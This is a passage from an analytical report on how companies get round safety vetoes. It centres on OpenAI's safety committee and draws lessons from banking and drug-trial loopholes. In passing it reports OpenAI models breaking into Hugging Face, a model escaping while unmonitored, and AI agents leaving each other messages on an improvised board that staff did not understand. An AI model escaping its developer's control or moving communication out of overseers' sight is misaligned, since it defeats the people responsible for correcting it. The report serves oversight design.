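Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on both the SSC and the nonprofit's board, adds much more. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, but he says other members of the SSC take these issues seriously. A director with his background is more likely to notice that a test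 is too easy or missing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he raises the share of cases in which the committee can judge for itself, though his time is limited too.

#### Staff who bring bad news

The committee also depends on OpenAI's own safety staff, who run the tests and know which results looked strange. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

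OpenAI then fired three safety researchers around the beginning of October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that the freedom to raise concerns is itself a safety mechanism, and urged OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

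OpenAI says it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) includes the company's reply to the claim that the firings will frighten others. The researchers deny acting outside their job mandates. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access she had already asked the IT department to remove, and that she reported it within minutes.

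Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI was justified, the firings could reduce what the SSC hears, because staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything similar, which could include talking to directors. In their joint letter, Balesni and the others say he discussed his work on keeping models easy to monitor with board members, and they mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo" that OpenAI never raised with them. A rule that any employee may contact the SSC without permission would remove some of the doubt.

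#### Outside assessors

The assessors whom OpenAI began to admit in November 2026 could give the committee a source of facts independent of the company's employees. The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit such access. The pilot gives the assessors less access than Altman had promised, according to Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors would help the SSC most if they sent it their findings directly, before management could comment on them.

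Even honest managers and good assessors can only pass on what they have understood. In May, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. Nobody understood what this meant, and OpenAI wiped the messages in early July while repairing a failed server. A report to the SSC would have helped little unless someone on the committee had recognized its importance.

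The SSC's two formal requests for delay don't show how much real authority it has. Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring real authority by how often a superior overrules a subordinate misses the proposals a subordinate drops because he expects a refusal. The committee may have made only two requests because management rarely brings it a model it would refuse, or because it rarely knows enough to object.

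### "Fraud on the board"

US corporate law offers a partial remedy when someone deceives a board. Courts normally defer to decisions that directors make in good faith. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, they may refuse to defer if an officer or director with a personal interest in the decision misled the rest of the board or hid something important from it. Lawyers call such deception "fraud on the board".

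A leading case is *Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1989. During an auction of the publisher Macmillan, its chief executive told his favoured bidder about a rival's offer and hid this from the board. The court would not let the board's approval protect the deal. It also criticised the directors for leaving the auction to management with so little supervision.

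By analogy, if an executive who stood to gain from a launch hid a dangerous test result from a safety committee, the committee's approval might not protect that executive in court. But most of the cases behind this analogy involve the sale of a company, and there is no known case about an AI safety committee. Someone with the right to sue would also have to learn about the hidden result, which would probably happen long after the model was in use. For a nonprofit like OpenAI's, the person with that right would often be a state attorney general.

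The doctrine also requires deception or concealment. A company that picks an easy test, tells the committee exactly how it works and reports the result honestly has probably not committed fraud on the board, even if half the models approved on that basis are unsafe.

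## Changing the committee or its rules instead of overruling it

A safety committee can have good information about a model and still fail to stop it, because somebody changes the committee or the standard it applies. Whoever appoints the members can replace those who object, or the company can dissolve the committee. Managers, staff or investors can pressure members into leaving. The company can also keep the members but rewrite the standard, so that a model that would have failed under the old one passes.

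If a committee of four needs three votes to approve a release, two objectors can block it, but the company can get approval by replacing just one of them with a supporter. Rule changes are the hardest of these moves to judge, because honest companies also revise their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as a normal feature of these policies, alongside promises to halt development.

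### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his post as board chair and resigned from the company the same day. The board publicly gave as its reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

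Mira Murati took over as interim chief executive but wanted Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them.

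Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the company, later told Fortune (2024) that there was "no turning back" once the three directors most focused on safety had gone, though he said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

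Nobody formally overrode the board. It had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and it agreed to the settlement that reversed its decision.

#### Defeated, or bad at explaining itself?

Toner and McCauley think the board lost because of financial pressure. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

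Critics of the directors think they had a reasonable chance and wasted it. The directors gave the staff a vague one-sentence explanation and added almost nothing to it for days, even when senior executives asked for examples. They also had no successor ready that the staff would accept. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without warning key stakeholders or making a full inquiry.

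WilmerHale also found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony that three of the six incidents behind the dismissal concerned safety reviews. The directors may have been more troubled by being misled about the reviews than by the risks of the products.

Toner has said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. This is a good reason for secrecy before 17 November, but it doesn't explain their silence afterwards.

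A better explanation would probably have won over some of the staff, but it might not have been enough, because even Sutskever, who had written a memo making the case against Altman, changed sides. A safety committee that refused to approve a flagship model could face the same kind of pressure even if it published its reasons that day.

### Axon and Google

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon followed its recommendation not to put face recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and its members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also discussed what controls a trial would need.

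On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with Axon to hold off, but nine days after the shooting its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop armed drones that would be stationed in schools and linked to surveillance cameras. This plan was much larger than the one the board had rejected.

Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project. News of the pause and the resignations came out almost together, amid wide public criticism, so it's hard to tell how much the resignations contributed. Axon had gone against the board's advice, but it hadn't circumvented a veto, because the board didn't have one.

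Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. The council had eight members and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, withdrew. Google said that "in the current environment" the council could not function as Google had wanted.

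Google closed the council under pressure from employees who thought the company had chosen the wrong members. The council had never met, so Google can't have closed it to escape its advice on a product. But a company that wanted to get rid of an inconvenient committee could learn from the case that a dispute over membership can end one before it has reviewed anything.

### When resignation works as an alarm

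The Axon members gave up very little by leaving. They had no vote on products, and their main asset was the credibility they lent the company, which they could withdraw in public. Toner and McCauley gave up votes that carried legal power, so their departure removed oversight. It also did little to warn anyone, because they left as part of a settlement, not in protest, and said little about their reasons for months.

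When committee members have a veto, the effect of resigning depends on the rules about empty seats. If releases require a quorum of the committee, a mass resignation stops them until someone appoints new members. If the full board can act in the committee's place, or silence counts as consent, the same resignation lets management go ahead without the committee's approval. Members thinking of leaving should first find out which rule applies.

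A resignation also has to alert people who can act in time. Axon had announced a plan but sold nothing, so it could stop easily. Resigning over a model whose weights are already public might inform a regulator, but the model could not be recalled. Members can also resign only once, so if Axon had restarted the drone project a year later, the nine who left could not have resigned again.

People who leave must also be free to explain why. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to agree in writing not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Jan Leike, who had co-led research there on controlling future AI systems, did speak out that month, complaining that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

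Less than two weeks later, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* shows that the company's announcement linked the committee to its next model rather than to Leike's criticism, though the criticism may have contributed to the decision.

### Hollinger v. Black

A Delaware court has restored a committee that a controlling stockholder tried to abolish. Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, the publisher of the Chicago Sun-Times and London's Daily Telegraph, through a holding company that had most of the votes. In November 2003, after an internal investigation into unauthorised payments to him and others, he agreed to step down as chief executive and support a search for the best deal for all the stockholders. He then secretly negotiated to sell the holding company to the British businessmen David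 and Frederick Barclay.

The board set up a committee of independent directors to respond. Black used his votes to change the bylaws, dissolving the committee and requiring the directors to be unanimous on important decisions. Because he was still a director, the unanimity rule gave him a veto over his opponents.

In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine accepted that stockholders can generally use a bylaw to abolish a committee, but he struck down Black's bylaws because Black had adopted them for an inequitable purpose. The principle comes from a 1971 Delaware case, *Schnell v. Chris-Craft*, which held that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the *Hollinger* decision in 2005.

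If someone with control over an AI developer abolished its safety committee days before a vote on a model, a court could apply the same reasoning. But the facts in *Hollinger* were extreme, because Black had broken a contract and misled his fellow directors. The court also looked at his purpose, and a company reorganising a committee can nearly always offer a respectable one, such as saving money or removing duplication.

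Someone also has to bring the case. Hollinger International sued Black because most of its directors were independent of him. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit, whose board would normally make any change to the committee and so is unlikely to sue over it. An attorney general would probably have to sue instead, and California's would at least have advance notice of the change.

### OpenAI's safety teams

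OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised the teams that study the risks of its models. A committee relies on such teams for tests and for warnings that management might not pass on. None of these teams had a veto, so closing one doesn't circumvent a veto by itself.

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team, to another research role. In October it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led, and moved its staff to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused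 staff had left by August 2024.

In early 2026 OpenAI also broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the members moved to other teams and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

#### The disputed report on Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. That would have been weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

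In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that these leaders, and another for AI self-improvement, all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement is still a team or whether the team has been "disbanded".

According to CTech, OpenAI said it made the change to integrate safety more deeply into development. It said much the same about Superalignment in 2024. The argument has some merit, because a specialist who works alongside the people building a model may notice a problem months before a separate team would. The drawback is that there may be nobody below Jain responsible for comparing risks across subjects, and the SSC has one fewer senior person to question. Because the leaders report to a safety executive rather than a product manager, the reorganisation is weak evidence of an attempt to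 avoid scrutiny.

### Who can change OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's leadership picks the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says are meant to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Replacing the chair alone can change the group's advice, because the Preparedness Framework lets the chair make any final decision the group needs. The public may not notice such a change. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a publication on AI, that the group had been working under a new leader, Sandhini Agarwal, for two months.

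The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the Framework, and leadership then decides on them, as it does on launches. The SSC has no vote on these changes, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Leadership can therefore change the definition of a dangerous model without the consent of the SSC, which may have to stop such a model.

Weakening the Framework matters less now that the SSC can halt a release even when the Framework's thresholds allow it. But it still makes a refusal harder to justify, because management can point out that the model passed.

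OpenAI promises that when it makes material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, it will present them to the SSC "for oversight" and publish them with reasons within 30 days. It could change a threshold on 1 March, launch a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March without breaking that promise.

#### The 2025 rewrite

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists 12 changes, one of which removed persuasion from the risks that could block a launch. Two months earlier, GPT-4.5 had reached the highest persuasion risk level allowed for release. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and said it would handle the risk through other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied that the need for wider solutions did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

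The list omits at least one change, the dropped commitment to test modified versions of older models. However, AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better", partly because it covered the risk of models misbehaving during internal use, but found it too vague to be much of a commitment.

The most contested addition is the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's risky release. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the danger to everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

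The last condition can allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could go down to 91% and still be more protective, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. That might add little risk while attackers can use the rival's model. But if the rival fixes or withdraws its model, OpenAI's would be the weak one, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old standard. There is no public record of OpenAI having used the clause.

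#### The 2026 rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Framework again. The immediate reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted "a broader approach" that would cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

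These are reasons to tighten a rule, and the measures OpenAI described did tighten its practice. But the timing was awkward, because management was redesigning the standard while a model was waiting to be judged. GPT-6 Astra came out in September under the old Framework and a set of new safeguards. A useful check on any such rewrite is to apply both the old and new rules to each model awaiting a decision. If the old rule would block a model that the new one would allow, the amendment is in effect a decision to release that model, and the committee should vote on it as a release decision.

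### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

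Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the same dangerous models will be built with less influence from the careful developer. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and separate recommendations for the whole industry.

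Risk reports give outsiders more information than a promise to pause does, but they don't stop anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The Wall Street Journal's explanation was competitive pressure, which he considers oversimplified but not wrong.

Anthropic made the change openly and gave reasons, so it resembles an override more than circumvention, although it set aside a rule rather than a committee's decision. No public evidence shows that the promise was holding up a particular model. Six weeks later, Anthropic's management still chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, though the policy did not require it.

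Anthropic has kept changing the policy. It published four versions in the first 20 months and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Under the 2025 policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is more of a check than OpenAI's Framework provides. Even so, anyone who relies on a promise in the policy has to confirm that the current version still includes it.

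## How similar rules were avoided in finance and medicine

Safety vetoes at AI developers are only a few years old, so little is known about how long a fix lasts after a company has found a way around a veto. Banks, drug companies and medical laboratories have been subject to comparable rules for decades. In the best-documented cases, some fixes worked, some only partly closed the loophole, and one never took effect.

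### Credit lines that lasted 364 days

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the first Basel Accord, which regulators from the main banking countries agreed in 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of an ordinary corporate loan. For a promise to make such a loan, it needed 8% of half the amount not yet borrowed if the promise lasted more than a year, and no capital if it lasted a year or less.

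On a $100 million credit line, the longer promise therefore required $4 million of capital ($100 million × 50% × 8%) and the shorter one required none. Banks responded by offering 364-day lines. Liberty Street Economics' *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018) finds little sign of such lines before US banks began to apply the accord in the early 1990s, and a great many soon afterwards. Customers also saved money, because fees on undrawn short lines fell by 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points relative to longer ones, or $50,000 to $60,000 a year on $100 million. So neither side had a reason to complain to a regulator.

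#### Conduits

Banks also used short credit lines to support conduits, companies they set up and managed but kept off their balance sheets. A typical conduit bought mortgages and other assets that would take three to five years to pay off, and borrowed the money from investors for 30 days or less at a time. The bank promised to repay the investors if the conduit couldn't borrow again.

Regulators required banks to hold as much capital for a promise to cover losses on the assets as for a loan, but none for a promise to cover only a shortage of cash. Banks wrote cash-shortage promises that excluded assets in default, but defined default so that investors were almost always due repayment before the assets met the definition. In practice, the promises therefore covered losses too. On $100 million of assets, a bank avoided holding the full $8 million of capital that a loan would have required.

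This was no secret. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) quotes a 2003 guide from the rating agency Moody's that describes the capital saving as a benefit of conduits. The paper also gives good evidence that the saving was a main reason banks set conduits up. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of the promises that saved capital, but not of the promises that didn't. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital whether assets were in a conduit or on the bank's balance sheet, banks sponsored no conduits.

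After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the body that sets US accounting standards tried and failed to make banks put conduits back on their balance sheets. A bank could avoid this by selling a conduit's expected losses to someone else. Defaults had been rare, so the expected losses were tiny, and the notes that banks sold to cover them came to about 0.1% of the conduits' assets. The banks kept the risk of any larger loss. Citibank restructured conduits worth $93 billion and left less than $1 billion of that on its balance sheet.

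US bank regulators then weakened the repair themselves. In July 2004 they permanently excluded conduits' assets from the main capital calculation, even when accountants counted those assets as the bank's own. They began to require capital for the credit lines, but the OCC (2004), one of the regulators, announced a factor of only 10% for lines of a year or less, which meant $800,000 of capital for a $100 million line. Conduits, which had stopped growing in 2001, now grew again, and by July 2007 they had $1.3 trillion of debt outstanding.

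In August 2007, investors, alarmed by mortgage losses, stopped lending to conduits. Acharya and colleagues found that investors protected by the banks' promises of cash were repaid in full, and that only 2.5% of conduits' debt defaulted by the end of 2008. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. The banks had carried the risk throughout while holding almost no capital against it.

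#### How well the repairs held

Regulators took much longer to remove the one-year threshold than banks had taken to exploit it. The table shows the capital a bank needs for an undrawn $100 million credit line to an ordinary company, assuming the same 8% requirement throughout.

| | Up to a year | More than a year |
|---|---|---|
| **First Basel Accord (1988)** | None | $4 million |
| **Basel II (2004)** | $1.6 million | $4 million |
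| **Final Basel III standards** | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |

The 364-day line became less popular once Basel II was settled. But *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) points out that Basel II did not fully remove the line's advantage. A line that the bank could cancel at any time also still needed no capital. The final Basel III standards treat short and long lines alike, which Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026) describes as the end of favourable treatment for 364-day facilities. In the United States the change was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the law firm Cadwalader, so for more than 30 years American banks had had some reason to limit lines to 364 days.

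Regulators tightened the rules on conduits after the crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee announced a 50% factor for conduits' credit lines of any length, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2010) ended the 2004 exclusion and let regulators treat a separate entity as part of a bank if the bank bore its risks. Conduits have never returned to their 2007 size, though this is probably as much because the crisis deterred investors as because of the new rules' effect on banks.

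### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

Some commenters on the 2010 rule warned that stricter requirements would push banking business abroad. American banks soon moved part of their swaps trading abroad, though to escape a different law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The act set new US rules for reporting, trading and clearing swaps, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforced. In 2013 the CFTC said that a bank's foreign affiliate would face less scrutiny if the US parent did not guarantee its trades, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*.

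Banks then removed the guarantees. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes a large US bank that deleted them from its London affiliate's contracts with about 20 foreign dealers, which kept both the affiliate and the dealers outside the US rules. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) reported that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades had seemingly vanished from the market data. It named Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among the banks involved. In some cases, staff in the United States still negotiated the swap, and the bank then assigned it to the foreign affiliate.

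When a parent stops guaranteeing an affiliate, the affiliate's trading partners lose a legal claim on the parent. If the parent would let the affiliate fail, less risk reaches the United States and lighter US rules make sense. But a parent may pay anyway to protect its reputation. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet, although no contract obliged it to. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, similarly said that trading swaps abroad could endanger the US parent even if the trading was well within the rules.

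The CFTC wrote to the five banks in July 2014 to ask about the practice. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reported that Massad later proposed to cover offshore units even if the parent was not explicitly liable for their trades. In June 2015 the CFTC proposed to do this by applying US rules on margin, the collateral that each side posts against losses, to any affiliate included in a US parent's consolidated results. *CFTC casts margin net to catch US banks’ affiliates* reported that lawyers were already questioning whether US regulators had the power to do this.

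The CFTC's 2016 margin rule is harder to avoid than the guarantee test because a bank can't easily leave a subsidiary out of its accounts, but it covers only margin on swaps that don't go through a clearing house. *Double standards*, an article on the proposal, noted that the 2013 guidance would still let the same affiliates avoid the CFTC's other swap requirements. When the CFTC replaced much of that guidance in 2020, it created a new category for risky foreign subsidiaries but excluded those of US bank holding companies, on the ground that the Federal Reserve already supervised them. The CFTC never extended the margin rule's test to most other swap requirements.

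### Drug trials that were really marketing

The closest precedent for a safety committee is the institutional review board, a panel that can block a trial on human subjects. In 1999 such boards approved ADVANTAGE, a Merck trial that compared the stomach effects of the company's painkiller Vioxx with those of an older drug, naproxen. According to *Bad seed?*, the trial had 600 sites and more than 5,500 patients, or about nine per site.

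*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) used Merck's internal documents to argue that the company's 1999 ADVANTAGE trial of Vioxx was a seeding trial, a study designed to look like research but intended mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a drug. Merck's marketing division designed the trial and handled the data, and the company hid the trial's marketing purpose from the patients, doctors and review boards. The head of a Merck research division called the study "intellectually redundant". A marketing employee accepted that it might be a seeding study but wrote, "let's not call it that in our internal documents". NEJM Clinician reports that after regulators approved Vioxx, Merck closely tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it.

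Merck disputed the findings. Its head of scientific affairs said in a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM+M that the researchers had relied on a limited selection of documents and had blurred the line between the company's scientific and marketing departments. Two of the researchers had also worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck over Vioxx. A trial can serve both science and sales, so the documents don't prove that ADVANTAGE had no scientific value. But the limited selection doesn't explain why the review boards never learned of the marketing aim.

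STEPS, a 1990s trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, was similar. Parke-Davis, the drug's maker, recruited 772 doctors, who enrolled 2,759 patients, an average of fewer than four each. Researchers published their analysis of the trial only in 2011, after lawsuits had produced a full set of company documents and depositions, according to The Hospitalist's *Subverting the Scientific Process*. They concluded that Parke-Davis had used the trial to promote the drug and increase prescribing, Science-Based Medicine's *The Neurontin Seeding Trial* reports. MDedge notes that two of these researchers, too, were paid consultants for the side opposing the company in the litigation.

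In both cases the evidence emerged through lawsuits about other matters. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who was not involved in the ADVANTAGE study, told ABC7 New York that he thought seeding trials were to some extent standard practice but came to light only when a court made a company hand over its files. Without such files, outsiders have to judge a trial by its design. *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, a Norwegian study, examined the design of a trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole. About 400 family doctors had each enrolled a handful of patients, the sample was larger than usual for the question, and doctors and patients knew which drug each patient took. The researchers found many typical features of a seeding trial but could not establish the company's intention.

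Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to prevent seeding trials, in which companies present marketing as research. A ban would still require someone to prove a trial's purpose. In 2004 Parke-Davis's parent company pleaded guilty to illegally marketing Neurontin for unapproved uses and paid $430 million, but presenting marketing as research was not part of the offence. Most proposals since then would have review boards and doctors question a trial's purpose before agreeing to it. This may help, but it depends on the company answering truthfully.

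### Tests for "research use only"

The FDA usually has to review a medical test before a company can sell it in the United States, unless the test is low-risk. A manufacturer can skip that review by labelling the product "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some laboratories buy such products and use them to diagnose patients anyway.

In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers should stop selling products labelled for research to laboratories they knew were using them on patients. Manufacturers and laboratories objected, and the final guidance in 2013 dropped the proposal. The FDA said instead that it would look at how a company marketed a product, not only at its label. A manufacturer is therefore at risk if it advertises a kit to hospitals for diagnosing cancer, but much safer if it sells the same kit without advertising that use or asking what buyers will do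 with it.

The larger gap was for tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. After Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, the agency generally chose not to enforce its rules against these in-house tests, most of which were then simple and local. Their use grew, and by the FDA's estimate, about 1,200 laboratories were offering some 80,000 of them by 2024. Many are legitimate. A hospital may design a test for a rare disease, for example, because no manufacturer would find it worth selling. But the blood-testing company Theranos also presented its tests as in-house while selling them to the public through pharmacies, and it later had to void or correct tens of thousands of results.

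In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended this leniency in stages over four years. Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that an in-house test is a professional service, not a "device" under the law, so the FDA had no authority over it. The agency did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording. The first stage would have begun in May 2025, so no laboratory had to comply.

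### What carries over to a safety committee

Banks ended credit lines at 364 days because a slightly longer line would have required millions of dollars of capital. A veto creates an even sharper cutoff, since a model either needs the committee's vote or doesn't. If a quantity such as computing power or number of users triggers the vote, the committee should expect proposals just below the threshold and treat a cluster of them as a warning. California's threshold of 10^26 operations could lead companies to keep training runs just under it, although a company that trains a smaller model to do so gives up some capability, whereas a bank gave up almost nothing by ending a credit line a day early.

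Misleading labels lasted for years in medicine because the people with authority to object looked at documents rather than at how the labels were used. A review board saw a plausible plan for ADVANTAGE, and nobody told it that Merck would count prescriptions. A committee that receives a proposal for a "research preview" can ask what the company will measure. If the launch team plans to track sign-ups and revenue but has assigned nobody to read failure reports, the preview is a product launch. The Norwegian researchers' signs also apply to previews. A preview with two million users is suspicious if 5,000 would be enough to answer its research question.

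It is difficult to find a test for affiliates that a company can't satisfy on paper. Banks sold 0.1% of a conduit's assets to pass a test based on expected losses, and deleted a paragraph to pass one based on guarantees. The SSC's oversight of OpenAI's "controlled affiliates" may have a similar weakness, depending on how OpenAI defines control. The 2010 capital rule and the CFTC's margin rule did better by attributing an affiliate to its parent based on risk or accounts. The equivalent test for an AI model might be based on who supplied the weights and who can cut off access.

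The FDA had good reasons for its 2024 rule, but it lost because it could not claim power the law had not given it. A safety committee that tries to fix gaps in its own remit could face the same problem. If it starts reviewing internal use or partner launches without a clear mandate, the company's lawyers may read its charter more narrowly during a dispute over a particular model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

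Unlike a regulator, a board committee can't send inspectors to a partner, demand its records or fine it. Inside its own company, it depends largely on staff who work for management. It also can't count on litigation to reveal what it misses. The ADVANTAGE documents became public because people who had taken Vioxx sued Merck, but someone harmed by an AI model may never learn which model was involved, let alone whether a committee had reviewed it.

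But the committee has some advantages. It deals with one company rather than thousands, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold that everyone can apply the same way. It can ask to see a contract before management signs it, whereas the CFTC discovered the missing guarantees after the trades had moved. If it has a real right of approval, it can also refuse a doubtful proposal without proving in court that anyone meant to evade a rule.

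Detecting and fixing avoidance quickly matters more for AI than it did in these cases. The evidence on ADVANTAGE took nine years to appear, and the first serious fix to the 364-day threshold took 16 years. OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra lasted less than four weeks, so a fix that took even one year would come too late for every model that prompted it.

AI developers can also often change safety rules they adopted voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Banks and drug makers lacked this option. A bank could not repeal the Basel Accord, for example, so it had to work around it. The pressure to circumvent a veto should therefore be greatest where someone outside the company has made it hard to remove, as the attorneys general have at OpenAI.

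These precedents are also a biased sample, because people tend to study rules that failed badly rather than rules that companies obeyed. Unlike the research on drug-approval deadlines, most of this work has no comparison group. Spain and Portugal do offer a useful comparison, because their banks could have made money from conduits much as other European banks did, but would not have saved capital by using them.

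## Wording that closes the routes

Banks that ended credit lines at 364 days obeyed the capital rule exactly as written. A developer could likewise follow the wording of a safety veto while avoiding its purpose, so its drafters have to imagine how a company with good lawyers would read it. Delaware courts have often dealt with this problem in disputes over investors' vetoes.

### Investors' vetoes in Delaware

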